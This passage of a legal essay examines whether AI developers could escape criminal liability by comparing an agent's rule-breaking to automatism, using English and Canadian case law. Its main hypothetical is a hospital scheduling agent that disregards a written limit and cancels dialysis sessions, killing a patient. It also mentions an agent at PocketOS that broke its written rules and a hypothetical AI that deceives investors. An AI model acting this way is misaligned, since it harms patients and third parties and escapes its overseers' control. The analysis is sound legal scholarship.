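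This is convincing about the blow but not about the engineer. The programmers did not think of Move 37, but they could take credit for building a system that found it. An engineer can likewise deserve blame for building an arm that overrides its user near other people. The article's other reason for protecting developers is that liability might discourage them from making these limbs at all. That may be a good reason for Parliament to protect them, or to set up the insurance fund that the article proposes for victims, but it has nothing to do with involuntary movement.

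So even where AI is part of a limb, the limb belongs to the user, who can plead automatism. The manufacturer is in the position Toyota was in after Lee's crash.

### The dangerous dog

If an agent is not a limb, a court will look for another comparison. A dog is the obvious one, because it moves by itself and can follow orders but sometimes disobeys. The leading English case is the Court of Appeal's decision in *Robinson-Pierre v R* (2013).

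On 22 March 2012, police officers with a search warrant broke down the front door of Symieon Robinson-Pierre's house in east London. His pit bull terrier came downstairs and attacked them in the house, then in the front garden, then in the street. Two men came out of the house, and an officer shouted at them to call the dog off. One of them answered that there was nothing they could do. Armed officers eventually killed the dog. Robinson-Pierre told the police that it was not the dog's fault and that they should have knocked.

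The Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, as it then stood, made an owner guilty of an offence if their dog was "dangerously out of control in a public place". The trial judge told the jury it did not matter who had let the dog out. The jury convicted Robinson-Pierre over the three officers the dog injured in the street, and he received 22 months in prison.

On appeal, his lawyer accepted that the offence required no guilty state of mind but argued that it must require some voluntary act or omission. The lawyer relied on *Kilbride v Lake* (1962), a New Zealand case. Kilbride had parked his car with a valid certificate of fitness on display, and the certificate disappeared while he was away. A lower court convicted him of operating a vehicle that did not display a current certificate. The appeal judge held that he had committed no offence, because nobody should be criminally responsible unless "there was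 some other course open to him". Although nothing had gone wrong with Kilbride's body, the judge applied the idea of involuntariness to an event in the outside world, and the developer wants an English court to do the same.

The Court of Appeal refused to treat this as a rule that binds Parliament. English law already contained offences that people could commit without causing anything. In 1933 the courts upheld a Frenchwoman's conviction for being "found" in the United Kingdom after the police had brought her there in custody. In another case, they upheld a man's conviction for being drunk on a highway to which the police had taken him. Parliament can create such offences, and the only question is whether it has done so.

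The court decided that the 1991 Act required the prosecution to prove an act or omission by the owner, "with or without fault", that made a more than minimal contribution to the dog being out of control in public. It quashed the convictions because the trial judge had kept that issue from the jury. It added that a properly directed jury would probably have convicted, since Robinson-Pierre had not tried to take control of the dog before it reached the street.

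Courts have kept the test in later cases. *Dangerous Dogs, Postal Workers and the "Householder" Defence* describes its use in an appeal about a postal worker who put their fingers through a letter box. Albion Chambers (2026) cites the test in an account of a prosecution over a fatal attack.

The one attraction of the dog comparison for a developer is that a court might still require some contribution from the developer itself, even if Parliament made developers liable for harm done by their agents. But the hospital developer contributed by supplying and running the agent, and arguably by leaving it running all weekend. The requirement is easy to meet if it doesn't include fault.

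The Act also gave an owner a defence if somebody else was in charge of the dog and the owner reasonably believed that person to be fit and proper. A developer might argue that it had handed its agent to a hospital, which it reasonably believed to be fit and proper. That argument would be strong if the hospital ran the agent on its own computers, but weaker if the developer hosted the agent and so kept some control over it.

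For the developer, the worst feature of the comparison is that the dog being out of control is part of the offence, so an owner who tells the court that his dog had stopped obeying him helps to prove the case against himself.

### The child and the employee

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce preferred to compare an autonomous AI system with a child. Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* that courts do not usually treat a child's limited autonomy as breaking the chain of causation, even when the child acts deliberately. An adult who gives matches to a small boy can therefore be a cause of a fire the boy starts, even though he chose to strike them.

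On this view, the agent's choice of the dialysis list would not break the causal link between the developer and the patient's death. The comparison is useful because it accepts that the agent can make choices without letting the developer use those choices to avoid responsibility. But it concerns only causation in civil cases, and it leaves out much of what makes a developer different from a parent, such as designing the agent, running forty copies of it and selling its services to hospitals.

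The developer was selling an agent that does a booking clerk's work, so an employee is a closer comparison than a human body. Under vicarious liability, English law can make an employer pay for an employee's civil wrongs even if the employer did nothing wrong. As Mandagere notes, this cannot make anyone liable for an AI system's own actions, because it requires a wrong by another person and an AI system is not a person in law.

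The comparison still suggests how a court might think about a disobeyed instruction. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver obstructed a rival company's bus despite his employer's written orders not to. The employer had to pay for the damage because the driver had been doing his job, however badly. His conduct would not have been seen as an involuntary movement by the company. The hospital agent was also doing its job in a way that its written instructions prohibited.

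### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin keep part of the comparison with employees but drop the idea that the agent has a mind. They point out that many legal rules depend on what someone intended, so if AI programs have no intentions, a company might escape those rules by using a program in place of a person.

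They would close that gap in two ways. First, the law should presume, where necessary, that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Second, where a rule would require proof that a human being acted purposely, knowingly or recklessly, the people who design, maintain and use the program should have to take reasonable care. People whom the law already holds to a higher standard, such as trustees and others in positions of trust, should have to meet that same standard when they use AI.

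Ayres and Balkin argue that the law considers people's intentions mainly to protect human liberty, and because stricter rules might frighten people out of doing harmless or valuable things. They set intention aside for programs because a program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened. The voluntary act requirement also protects human beings from punishment for movements they could not help. On Ayres and Balkin's reasoning, a company cannot claim that protection on behalf of its software.

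The argument is less secure in criminal law than in its own examples, which are civil disputes over defamation and copyright. Developers employ people, who can go to prison. If carelessness replaced recklessness as the fault required for a serious offence, those people could be punished for ordinary mistakes. The proposal makes more sense where the offence already depends on negligence, or where the defendant is a company facing a fine.

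Gervais and Nay reach a similar position by separating two questions that arguments about "AI personhood" tend to confuse: whether an AI system is a legal person (status) and who should answer for its conduct (attribution). They say attribution "can operate without status", according to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker. They propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. A court that took this approach could find that the hospital agent cancelled the sessions in pursuit of a goal, and then decide which company should answer for it, without treating the agent as a person or a limb.

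Ayres and Balkin would hold people responsible for what an AI agent does on their behalf, for training or supervising it carelessly, and for hosting a program that creates foreseeable risks to its users or to others. The developer in the hospital case trained and hosts the agent, and the dialysis patient was one of the other people it put at risk. They also insist that replacing a person with a machine should not lower anyone's duty of care. If the developer had supplied the hospital with a human clerk who cleared the dialysis list against written orders, the prosecution would have asked how the company trained the clerk, what it knew about the clerk's previous work, and why nobody was supervising.

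## Look for fault before the loss of control

All three questions about the clerk concern what the company did before the weekend. A court would ask much the same about the agent, even if the developer had somehow persuaded it that the agent was a kind of limb and that all control was lost, because prior fault could still defeat the plea.

Jahangir, Child and Crombag explain in *Prior fault and contrived criminal defences* that criminal law normally judges the moment of the alleged offence and leaves out the defendant's earlier conduct. The main reason for an exception is that people could otherwise manufacture their own excuses. The paper's example is a killer who hands her victim a knife, goads him until he lashes out, then shoots him in supposed self-defence.

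They argue that earlier fault works differently in automatism. The killer with the knife has committed a crime, and her scheming takes away her excuse. Someone in a state of automatism has not committed a crime, because an element of the offence is missing, and the prosecution uses the earlier fault to supply it. If so, the earlier fault ought to match the missing element. Carelessness before release might supply what is missing in an offence of carelessness, but it should not turn a developer into an intentional wrongdoer.

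English law is broadly similar. The Law Commission explains that defendants who brought automatism on themselves are still entitled to an acquittal if the offence requires "specific intent", which mainly means intention, knowledge or dishonesty. Earlier fault matters for offences of "basic intent", which include those based on recklessness, negligence or strict liability. The charges a developer is most likely to face are in this category.

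### What the defendant should have known, and what he did know

The rule that a reasonably foreseeable incapacity is no excuse comes from *R v Quick* (1973), in which a nurse attacked a patient. e-lawresources' *R v Quick [1973] 3 WLR 26 Court of Appeal* recounts that Quick had taken too much insulin, eaten very little and drunk alcohol. He won his appeal because the trial judge had wrongly treated his condition as insanity, but he might well have lost in front of a jury. Lord Justice Lawton said jurors would have had to consider whether Quick had ignored his doctor's advice about regular meals. They would also have had to ask whether he had felt a hypoglycaemic episode coming on and, if so, why he had not eaten a lump of sugar.

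*R v Bailey* (1983) also concerned a diabetic. Bailey went to see his former girlfriend's new partner, felt unwell, drank some sugar and water, and then hit the man with an iron bar. The trial judge told the jury that automatism was no defence if Bailey had brought it on himself. According to e-lawresources' *R v Bailey [1983] Crim LR 353 Court of Appeal*, Lord Justice Griffiths held that this was wrong and that the prosecution had to prove recklessness. In an assault case, that meant proving the defendant knew his behaviour was likely to make him "aggressive, unpredictable or uncontrolled", so that he might injure somebody. The court still upheld the conviction because the judge's mistake had not made it unsafe.

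The two approaches can lead to different results. Suppose a newly diagnosed diabetic never reads the leaflet telling him to eat after taking insulin, and he attacks someone while his blood sugar is low. He could reasonably have foreseen the danger, so he has no excuse under the rule in *Quick*. But he did not actually know about it, so he may have one under *Bailey*.

The Law Commission treats *Bailey* as the current test for offences of basic intent, with an exception for risks that are obvious or "common knowledge". In 1983 the court thought that even diabetics did not generally know the danger of missing food after insulin, but by 2012 the Commission thought it reasonable to assume that they did. The exception therefore covers more risks as knowledge spreads, and a developer that could honestly plead ignorance when AI agents were new may not be able to do so a few years later.

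The law already treats taking drink or dangerous drugs as this kind of fault. *R v Coley* (2013) concerned a heavy cannabis user who carried out a knife attack in the house next door, possibly during a psychotic episode. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) reads the case as ruling out automatism for people whose voluntary intoxication causes an acute state of involuntary behaviour. The prosecution does not have to prove that the defendant foresaw what the cannabis would do to him.

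So a developer would want the court to compare its agent to insulin rather than cannabis. That comparison seems fair for a scheduling agent, since hospitals have a good reason to use one and it usually works as intended. The developer would find the comparison harder to make if it was running a model without safeguards to test how well the model could hack.

English law treats earlier fault inconsistently. Duress excuses people who commit crimes under threat, but in *Hasan* (2005) the House of Lords refused it to anyone who voluntarily associates with criminals and "ought reasonably to know" that they might use threats. The insanity defence has no rule about earlier fault. Jahangir and colleagues quote the Law Commission's 2013 discussion paper, which noted that a person who culpably fails to take medicine and loses all capacity as a result can still get the insanity verdict. A judge hearing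 the first automatism-style plea would have some freedom to choose a standard, and could use *Hasan* as a precedent for asking what the developer should have known.

### Driving with known epilepsy

In 1955 Emil Decina had an epileptic seizure while driving in Buffalo, New York, and his car killed four children. In *People v Decina* (1956), New York's highest court held that prosecutors could charge him with causing death by culpably negligent driving. Although he was unconscious when the car hit the children, he had chosen to drive alone knowing that he could have a seizure at any time. He still won a new trial because the jury had heard what he told a doctor in confidence.

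The offence covered the journey, which began with a voluntary decision, so this reasoning does not require voluntary conduct during the later event. A prosecutor who charged the hospital developer over its decision to release the agent would be using the same reasoning.

Judge Desmond dissented on this point, objecting that on the majority's view the recklessness consisted of driving at all. The same objection applies to AI, because if developers know that any agent may occasionally exceed its limits, releasing any agent could become a crime. But Decina drove alone, and nothing in the car would have stopped it if he lost consciousness. A developer can release an imperfect agent with a block that stops it from reaching anything dangerous, and the prosecution would then have to show that the block was inadequate.

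In England, a defendant who knew of earlier attacks is not always at fault for a later one. In *R v Gilbert* (2006), a diabetic woman was tried for causing death by dangerous driving. She had had three previous episodes of low blood sugar, all without warning, and had not followed the recommendation to check her glucose level before driving. The judge directed the jury to acquit her because she was not at fault. That ruling is hard to reconcile with *Decina*, and a developer that had ignored a minor warning would cite it.

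### Canada's two risks

Canada developed the most useful test after its first attempt failed. On 12 January 2018, Matthew Brown took alcohol and magic mushrooms at a party in Calgary and lost touch with reality. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2022) describes how he broke into a nearby home and attacked a woman, permanently injuring her. He had no criminal record or history of mental illness, and he said he remembered nothing.

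Section 33.1 of the Criminal Code, as it then stood, denied the automatism defence to people who committed violent offences after choosing to become intoxicated. In *R v Brown* (2022), the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously struck the section down and restored Brown's acquittal. According to the official summary in *Canada Supreme Court Reports* (2022), the section equated a decision to take drugs with a decision to be violent. A court could use it to convict someone who had taken a legal substance and had no reason to expect either automatism or violence.

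The court suggested that Parliament could either create a separate offence of criminal intoxication or make people liable for the violent offence itself if a loss of control and bodily harm were both reasonably foreseeable when they took the drug. Parliament chose the second option, and the new section came into force about six weeks after the judgment.

Under the amended section of Canada's *Criminal Code* (2022), an extremely intoxicated person commits the offence if they had earlier "departed markedly" from the care a reasonable person would take with intoxicants. The court must consider whether it was objectively foreseeable that taking the intoxicants could cause extreme intoxication and lead the person to harm someone. It must also consider anything the person did to avoid the risk.

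The Department of Justice Canada's *Questions and Answers* says that the prosecution need only show that the drug *could* lead to a violent loss of control, not that it probably would. A court weighs how likely the harm was against how serious it would be. Precautions such as having a sober person present count in the defendant's favour. Reasonable ignorance of the risk does too, but publicity can make ignorance unreasonable. The department thinks that after *Brown* and another well-known case, people ought to know that large quantities of magic mushrooms can cause a violent loss of control.

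The National Association of Women and the Law feared that prosecutors would find the test nearly impossible to meet. A speaker in a parliamentary discussion on openparliament.ca wondered whether people who had never been extremely intoxicated could say that they had no way of foreseeing it. This is a serious problem with human defendants, but less so with a developer, which can test a copy of its agent in a simulated hospital as often as it likes.

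Section 33.1 covers only intoxicated violence, so it would not apply to a developer, but a court could adapt its approach by asking:

1. Could a reasonable developer have foreseen that the agent might act outside its limits?
2. Could a reasonable developer have foreseen that someone might get hurt if it did?
3. Given those risks, did the developer fall far below a reasonable standard of care?

The case for finding earlier fault is strongest when the developer should have foreseen both that the system might break its rules and that someone could be seriously hurt if it did, but did little about either risk. Either risk can exist without the other. An agent that plays word games may break its rules every day without endangering anyone. A simple program that books dialysis by fixed rules could kill someone if it went wrong, but its maker may have had no reason to expect it to exceed those rules.

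### Tracing responsibility to an earlier choice

The Supreme Court of Canada said that holding intoxicated people accountable rests on a "philosophical idea" that people should not be able to create their own defence. Philosophers call the broader idea tracing. A drunk driver may be too drunk to steer, but we still blame him for the crash because we can trace it to his free choice to drink. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza defended a version of tracing in *Responsibility and Control* (1998).

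Fault can be hard to find in the earlier choice, because that choice may have looked innocent. In *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), Manuel Vargas imagines Jeff, a manager who lays off his staff very rudely. Rudeness now comes so naturally to Jeff that he may be unable to behave better. He became rude as a teenager by deliberately imitating boys who were popular with girls. Jeff seems blameworthy for how he treats his staff, but at fifteen he could hardly have foreseen that he would one day lay people off.

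Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in 2009 that Jeff did not need to foresee the layoffs, because he could foresee that he would treat people badly if he turned himself into a jerk. That seems right about Jeff, but it depends on how loosely one may describe what a person could foresee. Under a very loose description, almost everybody would count as responsible.

The hospital developer made a choice comparable to Jeff's. Suppose that during training it rewarded the agent for clearing backlogs quickly, as hospitals wanted, and this taught the agent to treat written limits as obstacles. A prosecutor could not convincingly trace the death to that decision unless somebody had reason to expect the side effect. The prosecutor would do better to trace it to a later decision, such as releasing the agent with only a written limit, because by then the developer knew where the agent would work and what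 its account might give it access to.

### What a developer might have done wrong

Several kinds of earlier conduct could amount to prior fault, and most have a counterpart in human cases.

| Developer's earlier conduct | Human counterpart | Developer's likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing the agent despite a warning | Decina setting off alone | The warning concerned a different and less serious problem |
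| Granting more access than the job needs | Carrying boiling water past a child when prone to spasms | The hospital set up the account |
| Skipping tests | Not checking blood sugar before driving | The tests would not have revealed the problem |
| Ignoring reports from users | Driving on after starting to feel drowsy | The reports were vague, and the company received thousands |
| Removing a safeguard | Giving up epilepsy medication | The safeguard was causing other failures |
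| Leaving the agent unwatched | Taking a strong drug with no sober person present | The hospital had agreed to supervise it |

None of this is prior fault unless it helped cause the loss of control or the harm. For example, excessive access let the hospital agent cancel thirty dialysis sessions once it had disregarded the limit in its instructions, but did not cause it to disregard that limit. Excessive access therefore bears mainly on the second of the three questions adapted from Canadian law, while skipped tests bear mainly on the first.

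Skipped tests are also the hardest to connect to the harm. If the agent breaks its limits in one of every thousand requests to clear a backlog, a developer that tries it on a hundred such requests has about a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. It would need around 3,000 trials for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one breach. A developer that skipped a hundred trials could therefore argue, with some justification, that running them would probably have made no difference. The prosecution would reply that a hundred trials was too few for software that can cancel medical treatment.

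### The hospital release, with and without a warning

Suppose that before release the developer gave the agent 1,000 requests to clear a backlog at an imaginary hospital.

In the first version, the agent once moved appointments at an eye clinic outside its assignment. A tester reported this and recommended an automatic block. The head of product read the report, decided that a late eye test would not do anyone much harm, and released the agent on schedule with only the written limit.

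In the second version, all 1,000 trials went smoothly and nobody raised a concern. An agent with the same flaw would get through all 1,000 trials without a problem about 37 percent of the time. The developer still relied on the written limit but had no sign that the agent would ignore it.

| Test | With the warning | Without the warning |
|---|---|---|
| *Quick*: could the developer reasonably have foreseen the loss of control? | Yes, so the plea fails | Arguable |
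| *Bailey*: did the developer know of the risk? | Yes as to loss of control, less clearly as to injury | No, so the plea survives unless the risk was common knowledge |
| *Coley*: did the developer choose to use something notoriously dangerous? | Probably not | Probably not |
| *Decina*: did the developer go ahead despite a known condition? | Yes | No |
| Section 33.1, adapted: were both risks foreseeable, and was the developer's care far below standard? | Probably | Both risks perhaps, but probably not the lack of care |
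| Tracing: was there an earlier free choice whose danger was visible? | Yes, the decision to release | Only if relying on a written limit was visibly dangerous |

Whether the warning establishes fault depends on the test. The head of product knew that the agent could cross its limits but thought the result would only be a nuisance. The Law Commission reads *Bailey* as requiring only awareness that control might be lost. Lord Justice Griffiths's wording for assault also requires the defendant to know that someone might get hurt, and the head of product could deny knowing that. The adapted Canadian test handles this better because it applies the standard of a reasonable person. A reasonable person who learned that the agent had reached the eye clinic would have asked which other clinics it could reach, and a block would have been a small burden compared with the harm it could prevent.

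In the version without a warning, the clean trials are good evidence of care. The prosecution's best reply is that a careful developer would not have trusted a written instruction to protect dialysis patients, especially after the PocketOS agent broke its written rules. How closely that incident has to resemble this one is a question of foreseeability. But even if both risks were foreseeable, a developer that found nothing in 1,000 trials can reasonably argue that it did not fall far below the expected standard.

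A test based on actual knowledge would treat some careless developers as leniently as careful ones. A company that ran no trials would know no more than the company whose trials went smoothly. The same might be true of a company whose tester wrote the report but whose head of product never opened it, because a tester is not a senior manager and the tester's knowledge may not count as the company's. *Bailey* protects individuals from punishment for dangers they honestly did not know about. Applied to a company, it would reward managers for failing to test systems or read reports. A court that allowed the plea at all should ask what a reasonable developer would have found out.

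Even the developer with clean trials could plead ignorance only until 21:13 on Friday, when its own computers recorded the first dialysis cancellation.

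## Decide what had to be foreseeable

How a court describes the cancellations largely determines whether the developer could have foreseen them before that Friday. Each description below fits what happened at the hospital that weekend.

| How a court might describe the event | Could a reasonable developer have foreseen it before release? |
|---|---|
| This agent would cancel dialysis sessions at this hospital | No |
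| A scheduling agent would stop patients getting treatment that keeps them alive | Arguable |
| An agent with write access to every booking (permission to change it) might make unauthorised changes, and patients might miss care | Yes |
| Something might go wrong | Yes, but the same is true of any product |

The developer's lawyers would describe the events in terms of dialysis and the prosecution in terms of write access. Both descriptions would be true, so the court needs a reason to prefer one.

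English judges have mostly dealt with this problem in cases about causation, where a defendant argues that a later event, called an intervening cause, stops the law from treating the defendant's conduct as the cause of the harm. The hospital developer would argue that the agent's move to the dialysis list was such an event. Judges are less likely to accept this argument if the event was reasonably foreseeable.

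### A burst tyre at 100 miles an hour

On 1 July 2018 Israr Muhammed was driving his wife and three children along the M62 motorway at more than 100 miles an hour. Another car was about ten metres behind, and witnesses thought the two drivers were racing. Then one of Muhammed's rear tyres burst. His car crossed the two inside lanes, went down an embankment and hit a tree. His three-year-old son died, and his wife and eleven-year-old daughter suffered very serious injuries.

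The tyre was 16 years old, and manufacturers recommended replacing tyres after ten. Old damage to its tread had triggered the blowout. But the car had passed its annual roadworthiness test four months earlier, and Muhammed said he had not known about the damage. A jury convicted him of causing death by dangerous driving, among other offences.

On appeal, his lawyer accepted for the sake of argument that the driving was dangerous but said the blowout had broken the chain of causation. An expert could not rule out a similar loss of control at 70 miles an hour, the legal limit. The lawyer argued that if a law-abiding driver could have lost control in the same way, the speeding had not caused the death.

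The Court of Appeal's *Muhammed, R. v* (2021) rejected that argument. Both experts agreed that higher speed made a blowout more likely and the car harder to control afterwards. The prosecution did not have to show that the "precise mechanism of the collision" was foreseeable. The court suggested imagining the sensible advice someone could have given the driver beforehand about the risks of driving like that. An adviser would have warned him about vehicle malfunctions, road conditions and other drivers without having to predict which of them would cause a crash.

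*Spurge* lets a driver plead a sudden defect only if the driver was in no way at fault for losing control. A burst tyre seems to be such a defect, but Muhammed was driving at more than 100 on an old tyre.

The hospital developer could adapt the point about 70 miles an hour by arguing that a more careful company's agent might also have strayed onto the dialysis list, because developers cannot reliably train agents to obey every written limit. The prosecution would reply that the lack of an automatic block made the agent's tendency to exceed such limits more dangerous, much as speed made the old tyre more dangerous.

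However, *Muhammed* is less useful to the prosecution than it looks. Because Muhammed's lawyer had conceded dangerous driving, the Court of Appeal only had to decide whether a driver already at fault should be held responsible for the result. The hospital developer would concede nothing, so the prosecution would first have to prove that the release was careless.

### The narrow question and the wide one

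The argument in *Muhammed* went back to *Girdler v Regina*, a 2009 appeal by a driver accused of causing two deaths, who said one of the dead drivers had caused the other's death. Ormerod and Laird (2020), in *Smith, Hogan, and Ormerod’s Criminal Law, 15th edition*, quote the direction the Court of Appeal proposed for juries in such cases. Under that direction, jurors had to be sure that a fatal crash "could sensibly have been anticipated" in the circumstances of the second collision.

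The direction leaves open how much detail belongs in "the circumstances". The trial judge in *R v A* (2020) included nearly all the detail. A woman who was driving her drunken friends home stopped on the hard shoulder of a motorway at 4.30 in the morning because they were irritating her. No lights were visible on her car. A truck swerved over from the outside lane and hit it, apparently because the truck driver had fallen asleep, and one of her passengers died.

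The judge asked whether anybody could have foreseen that, at that hour on a Saturday in very light traffic, a tired or distracted driver would career across all three lanes at high speed and come to his senses too late. The answer to such a specific question was almost bound to be no, and the judge stopped the trial. Ormerod and Laird report that the Court of Appeal thought the test too specific and ordered a retrial. According to the case summary *A, Regina v*, it was enough that another vehicle might foreseeably leave the carriageway and hit the parked car.

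The court relied on *R v Maybin*, a 2012 Canadian case described in Skolnik's *Responsibility and Intervening Acts* (2014). A man in a crowded bar touched a ball on Timothy Maybin's pool table, and Maybin and his brother punched him until he fell unconscious. A bouncer arrived and asked who had started the fight. When a customer pointed at the unconscious man, the bouncer hit him hard on the back of the head. The man died of a brain haemorrhage.

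Few people would have predicted that a bouncer would hit an unconscious customer, but the Supreme Court of Canada held that it was enough if a reasonable person could have foreseen the "general nature" of what happened and a risk of more than trivial harm. In an escalating bar fight, other customers or staff were likely to step in and might hurt someone. The brothers therefore had to face a new trial.

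In *Wallace, R v* (2018), the victim of an acid attack had later chosen euthanasia. The English Court of Appeal drew on *Maybin* and held that a jury could still find that the attacker had caused the victim's death. After *R v A* and *Muhammed*, an English developer will struggle to argue that the exact sequence of events had to be foreseeable.

### How general is too general

The prosecution cannot describe the event as vaguely as it likes either. *Maybin* required "some degree of specificity" about what intervened, so it was not enough that some kind of bodily harm was foreseeable. If the bouncer had shot the unconscious man, bar staff would still have intervened, but most people would hesitate to blame the brothers for the shooting.

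*R v Maybin*, TheCourt.ca's commentary on the decision, criticises the court for not identifying a "predictable and manageable approach". Skolnik considers the test too broad because the precise nature of the later act, or who did it, can affect how much blame the defendant deserves.

The court later split over the issue. Emanuel Lozada and Victor Ramos belonged to a group that attacked two men after a rave in Toronto. About 15 seconds into the fight, another member stabbed one of the men through the heart. The prosecution accepted that there was no evidence Lozada or Ramos knew or foresaw that anyone had a knife. The trial judge told jurors that it "may be enough" if it was foreseeable that the assaults would continue and do more than trivial harm.

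In *R. v. Lozada* (2024), three Supreme Court of Canada judges upheld the manslaughter convictions because they thought the trial judge's instructions were accurate when read as a whole. The two dissenting judges said jurors might have described the stabbing as an assault with a weapon and then decided that Lozada and Ramos could not reasonably have foreseen it. The majority thought that description was too narrow.

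The hospital developer would prefer the dissenting judges' approach. Its lawyers would say that moving an eye test and cancelling dialysis are as different as a punch and a stabbing.

The imaginary adviser in *Muhammed* could help a court choose between descriptions, although the judges did not use the adviser this way. A detail matters if knowing it beforehand would have changed the advice. An adviser who knew that the agent might be able to edit every booking would have recommended a block, whether the bookings were for dialysis or chemotherapy. The court can therefore leave out which treatment the agent cancelled. The description "something might go wrong" is too general because nobody could act on it.

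Suppose instead that the agent had made up advice about a patient's medicines and sent it to her. A block on bookings would not have prevented that, and the developer could fairly say that this was a different kind of event from the one it should have foreseen.

The developer's best reply is that the severity of the harm also affects the advice. An adviser who thought only eye tests were at risk might have accepted a written limit. But a hospital scheduling agent will work near urgent treatment, so a sensible adviser would have asked which bookings it could reach before calling the written limit adequate.

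### The robot that hurt a child

The Law Commission's discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) tests foreseeability with an imaginary robot that cleans people's homes without supervision. Its makers have followed every applicable standard, designed it to recognise people and avoid harming them, and tested it an enormous number of times without an injury. One day it injures an infant while cleaning. Nobody knows whether it mistook the child for rubbish or worked out that the house would stay cleaner if the child could not make a mess.

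The makers would say that they could not have foreseen this. The Law Commission points out that, under the civil law of negligence, even a very small risk can be reasonably foreseeable, and the exact way the harm happens does not have to be. For example, it might be foreseeable that a robot moving around the same rooms as an infant would somehow hurt the infant. The Commission sees a potential problem in applying this reasoning to AI, where "unexpected outcomes are expected", because it might make every harm by an unpredictable system foreseeable.

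If that is right, a court could find foreseeability in every AI case, and the test would no longer separate careful developers from careless ones. Worse, a developer that warned its customers that AI can be unpredictable would supply evidence against itself.

The Law Commission answers that foreseeability does not establish breach, meaning a failure to take the care the law requires. If the robot's makers took all reasonable precautions, they may not have breached any duty, and then they would not be liable in negligence, however foreseeable the injury was. A court would still separate careful developers from careless ones by looking at their precautions. The argument in the hospital case would then be mostly about the missing block, which seems a more useful subject for a trial than whether anyone could have imagined the dialysis list.

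That answer works for negligence and for offences based on carelessness, but not for an automatism-style plea. Under the rule in *Quick*, a defendant loses the plea if the loss of control was reasonably foreseeable, whatever precautions the defendant took. A developer that had taken every reasonable precaution would therefore lose the plea just because it knew that agents sometimes misbehave. It would be worst off under a strict-liability offence, where proving that it had been careful would not be a defence.

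A court that allowed the plea could avoid this result in two ways. It could add a separate question about the developer's care, as the Canadian law on extreme intoxication does. Or it could refuse to treat general knowledge about AI as enough, since the law on human automatism already draws a similar line. Judges look for something that should have warned the particular driver, such as a missed meal after insulin. They do not deny the defence to all drivers just because every driver knows that people occasionally lose consciousness at the wheel. For a developer, the equivalent warning would be a fact about the particular agent or how it would be used, such as that its account could edit every booking and only a written instruction restrained it.

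### When the offence sets the description

For some offences, the law specifies the risk that had to be foreseeable. The Judicial Office's annual review, *In the Court of Appeal (Criminal Division) 2019–2020* (2021), sets out the elements of gross negligence manslaughter from *R v Broughton* (2020). When the defendant breached a duty of care, there must have been a "serious and obvious risk of death" that was reasonably foreseeable. A risk of serious injury is not enough, and neither is a risk that might have become apparent only "on further investigation".

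*R v Kuddus* (2019) shows how much this can help a defendant. A 15-year-old girl with a nut allergy died after eating a takeaway meal. Her friend had typed "nuts, prawns" in the comments box when ordering. The manager saw the printed order, but there was no evidence that anyone told Kuddus, who owned the takeaway and worked as a chef there. The Court of Appeal quashed his manslaughter conviction. Ormerod and Laird explain that a reasonable person with the knowledge available to Kuddus would have foreseen only a chance that a risk of death might arise.

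The court also held that a risk to the class of people to whom the defendant owed a duty was enough, even if the risk to the particular victim was not foreseeable. So if anyone at the hospital developer owed a duty to the hospital's patients generally, it would not help them to say that nobody could have known this woman was in danger.

*Kuddus* could still protect the head of product who released the agent after reading that it had moved some eye appointments. That report made further unauthorised changes foreseeable. But if the danger to life would have emerged only through further questions, the risk of death was not obvious when the head of product approved the release. Describing what had to be foreseeable as widely as "unauthorised changes" might defeat the company's automatism-style plea, but it would not be enough to convict the head of product of manslaughter.

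### What somebody actually foresaw

The test of what a reasonable person would have foreseen is objective, so the defendant's own thoughts do not decide it. The direction in *Girdler* allowed judges to remind jurors that they were "not concerned with what the defendant foresaw". Recklessness, by contrast, generally requires the prosecution to prove that the defendant was aware of a risk and took it unreasonably.

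The Law Commission gives the example of a company that lets an AI system handle all its messages to investors, with no employee checking them. The system learns that false statements about the company's products are persuasive and starts making them. Making a false statement to induce someone to invest can be a crime if the company knows the statement is false or is reckless about whether it is true. The Commission thinks recklessness might be difficult to prove, partly because the company was not aware of any particular statement.

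That seems too generous to the company, which could be aware that its system might make false statements without having read any of them. According to the same paper, AI models "routinely" produce false information that looks credible. An executive who knew this and still had nobody check the messages would find it hard to deny any awareness of the risk, although the prosecution would also have to show that taking the risk was unreasonable.

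In the hospital case, the prosecution would rely on the eye-clinic report to prove awareness. Without it, people at the company knew at most that AI agents sometimes break their instructions. Almost everyone who builds agents knows that, and if a court treated it as awareness of the relevant risk, almost every release would be reckless.

### The date that counts

Courts ask what was foreseeable at the time of the defendant's conduct. That time was the breach of duty in *Broughton* and the brothers' attack in *Maybin*. The adviser in *Muhammed* likewise has to speak before the crash. Once a patient has died, the danger of a written limit looks obvious, so a judge would have to warn jurors against hindsight.

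The prosecution must therefore tie its evidence to a particular decision. Suppose the developer released the agent in March 2026. The PocketOS deletion happened on 24 April, so the prosecution could not use it to show that the developer should have known better in March. But the developer went on hosting the agent and could have added a block at any time. If the hospital weekend was in September, the prosecution could argue that the developer should have learned from PocketOS, and charge the developer over its failure to act during the summer.

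If the charge concerned supervision, the date could be as late as the weekend itself. By the time the agent reached the booking of the woman who died, the developer's log already contained other dialysis cancellations. Anyone who read it could have foreseen even the most narrowly described event, that this agent would cancel dialysis at this hospital.

Nobody read the log. An engineer accused of manslaughter would compare it to the printed order that never reached Kuddus, though the engineer could have opened the log at any time. The comparison would help the company less, because the prosecution would ask why it had arranged things so that nobody read the log.

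## Weigh the evidence of what the developer could foresee

The agent's log proves only what the developer could have foreseen once the weekend had begun. The prosecution would need other evidence of what the developer could have foreseen at the release in March and during the months of hosting that followed. It could use the developer's own tests, earlier incidents, outside evaluations, and laws that identify loss of control as a risk.

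### The developer's own tests

A company's internal documents are often the most damaging evidence against it, because they record what its staff knew and when. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives examples from American product cases. In *Grimshaw v Ford Motor Co* (1981), Ford's cost-benefit analyses, the "Pinto Memos", were evidence that it knew about a danger in its cars' fuel systems. In *Toole v Baxter Healthcare* (2000), an appeal court let the jury see a manufacturer's internal study of the risks of its breast implants.

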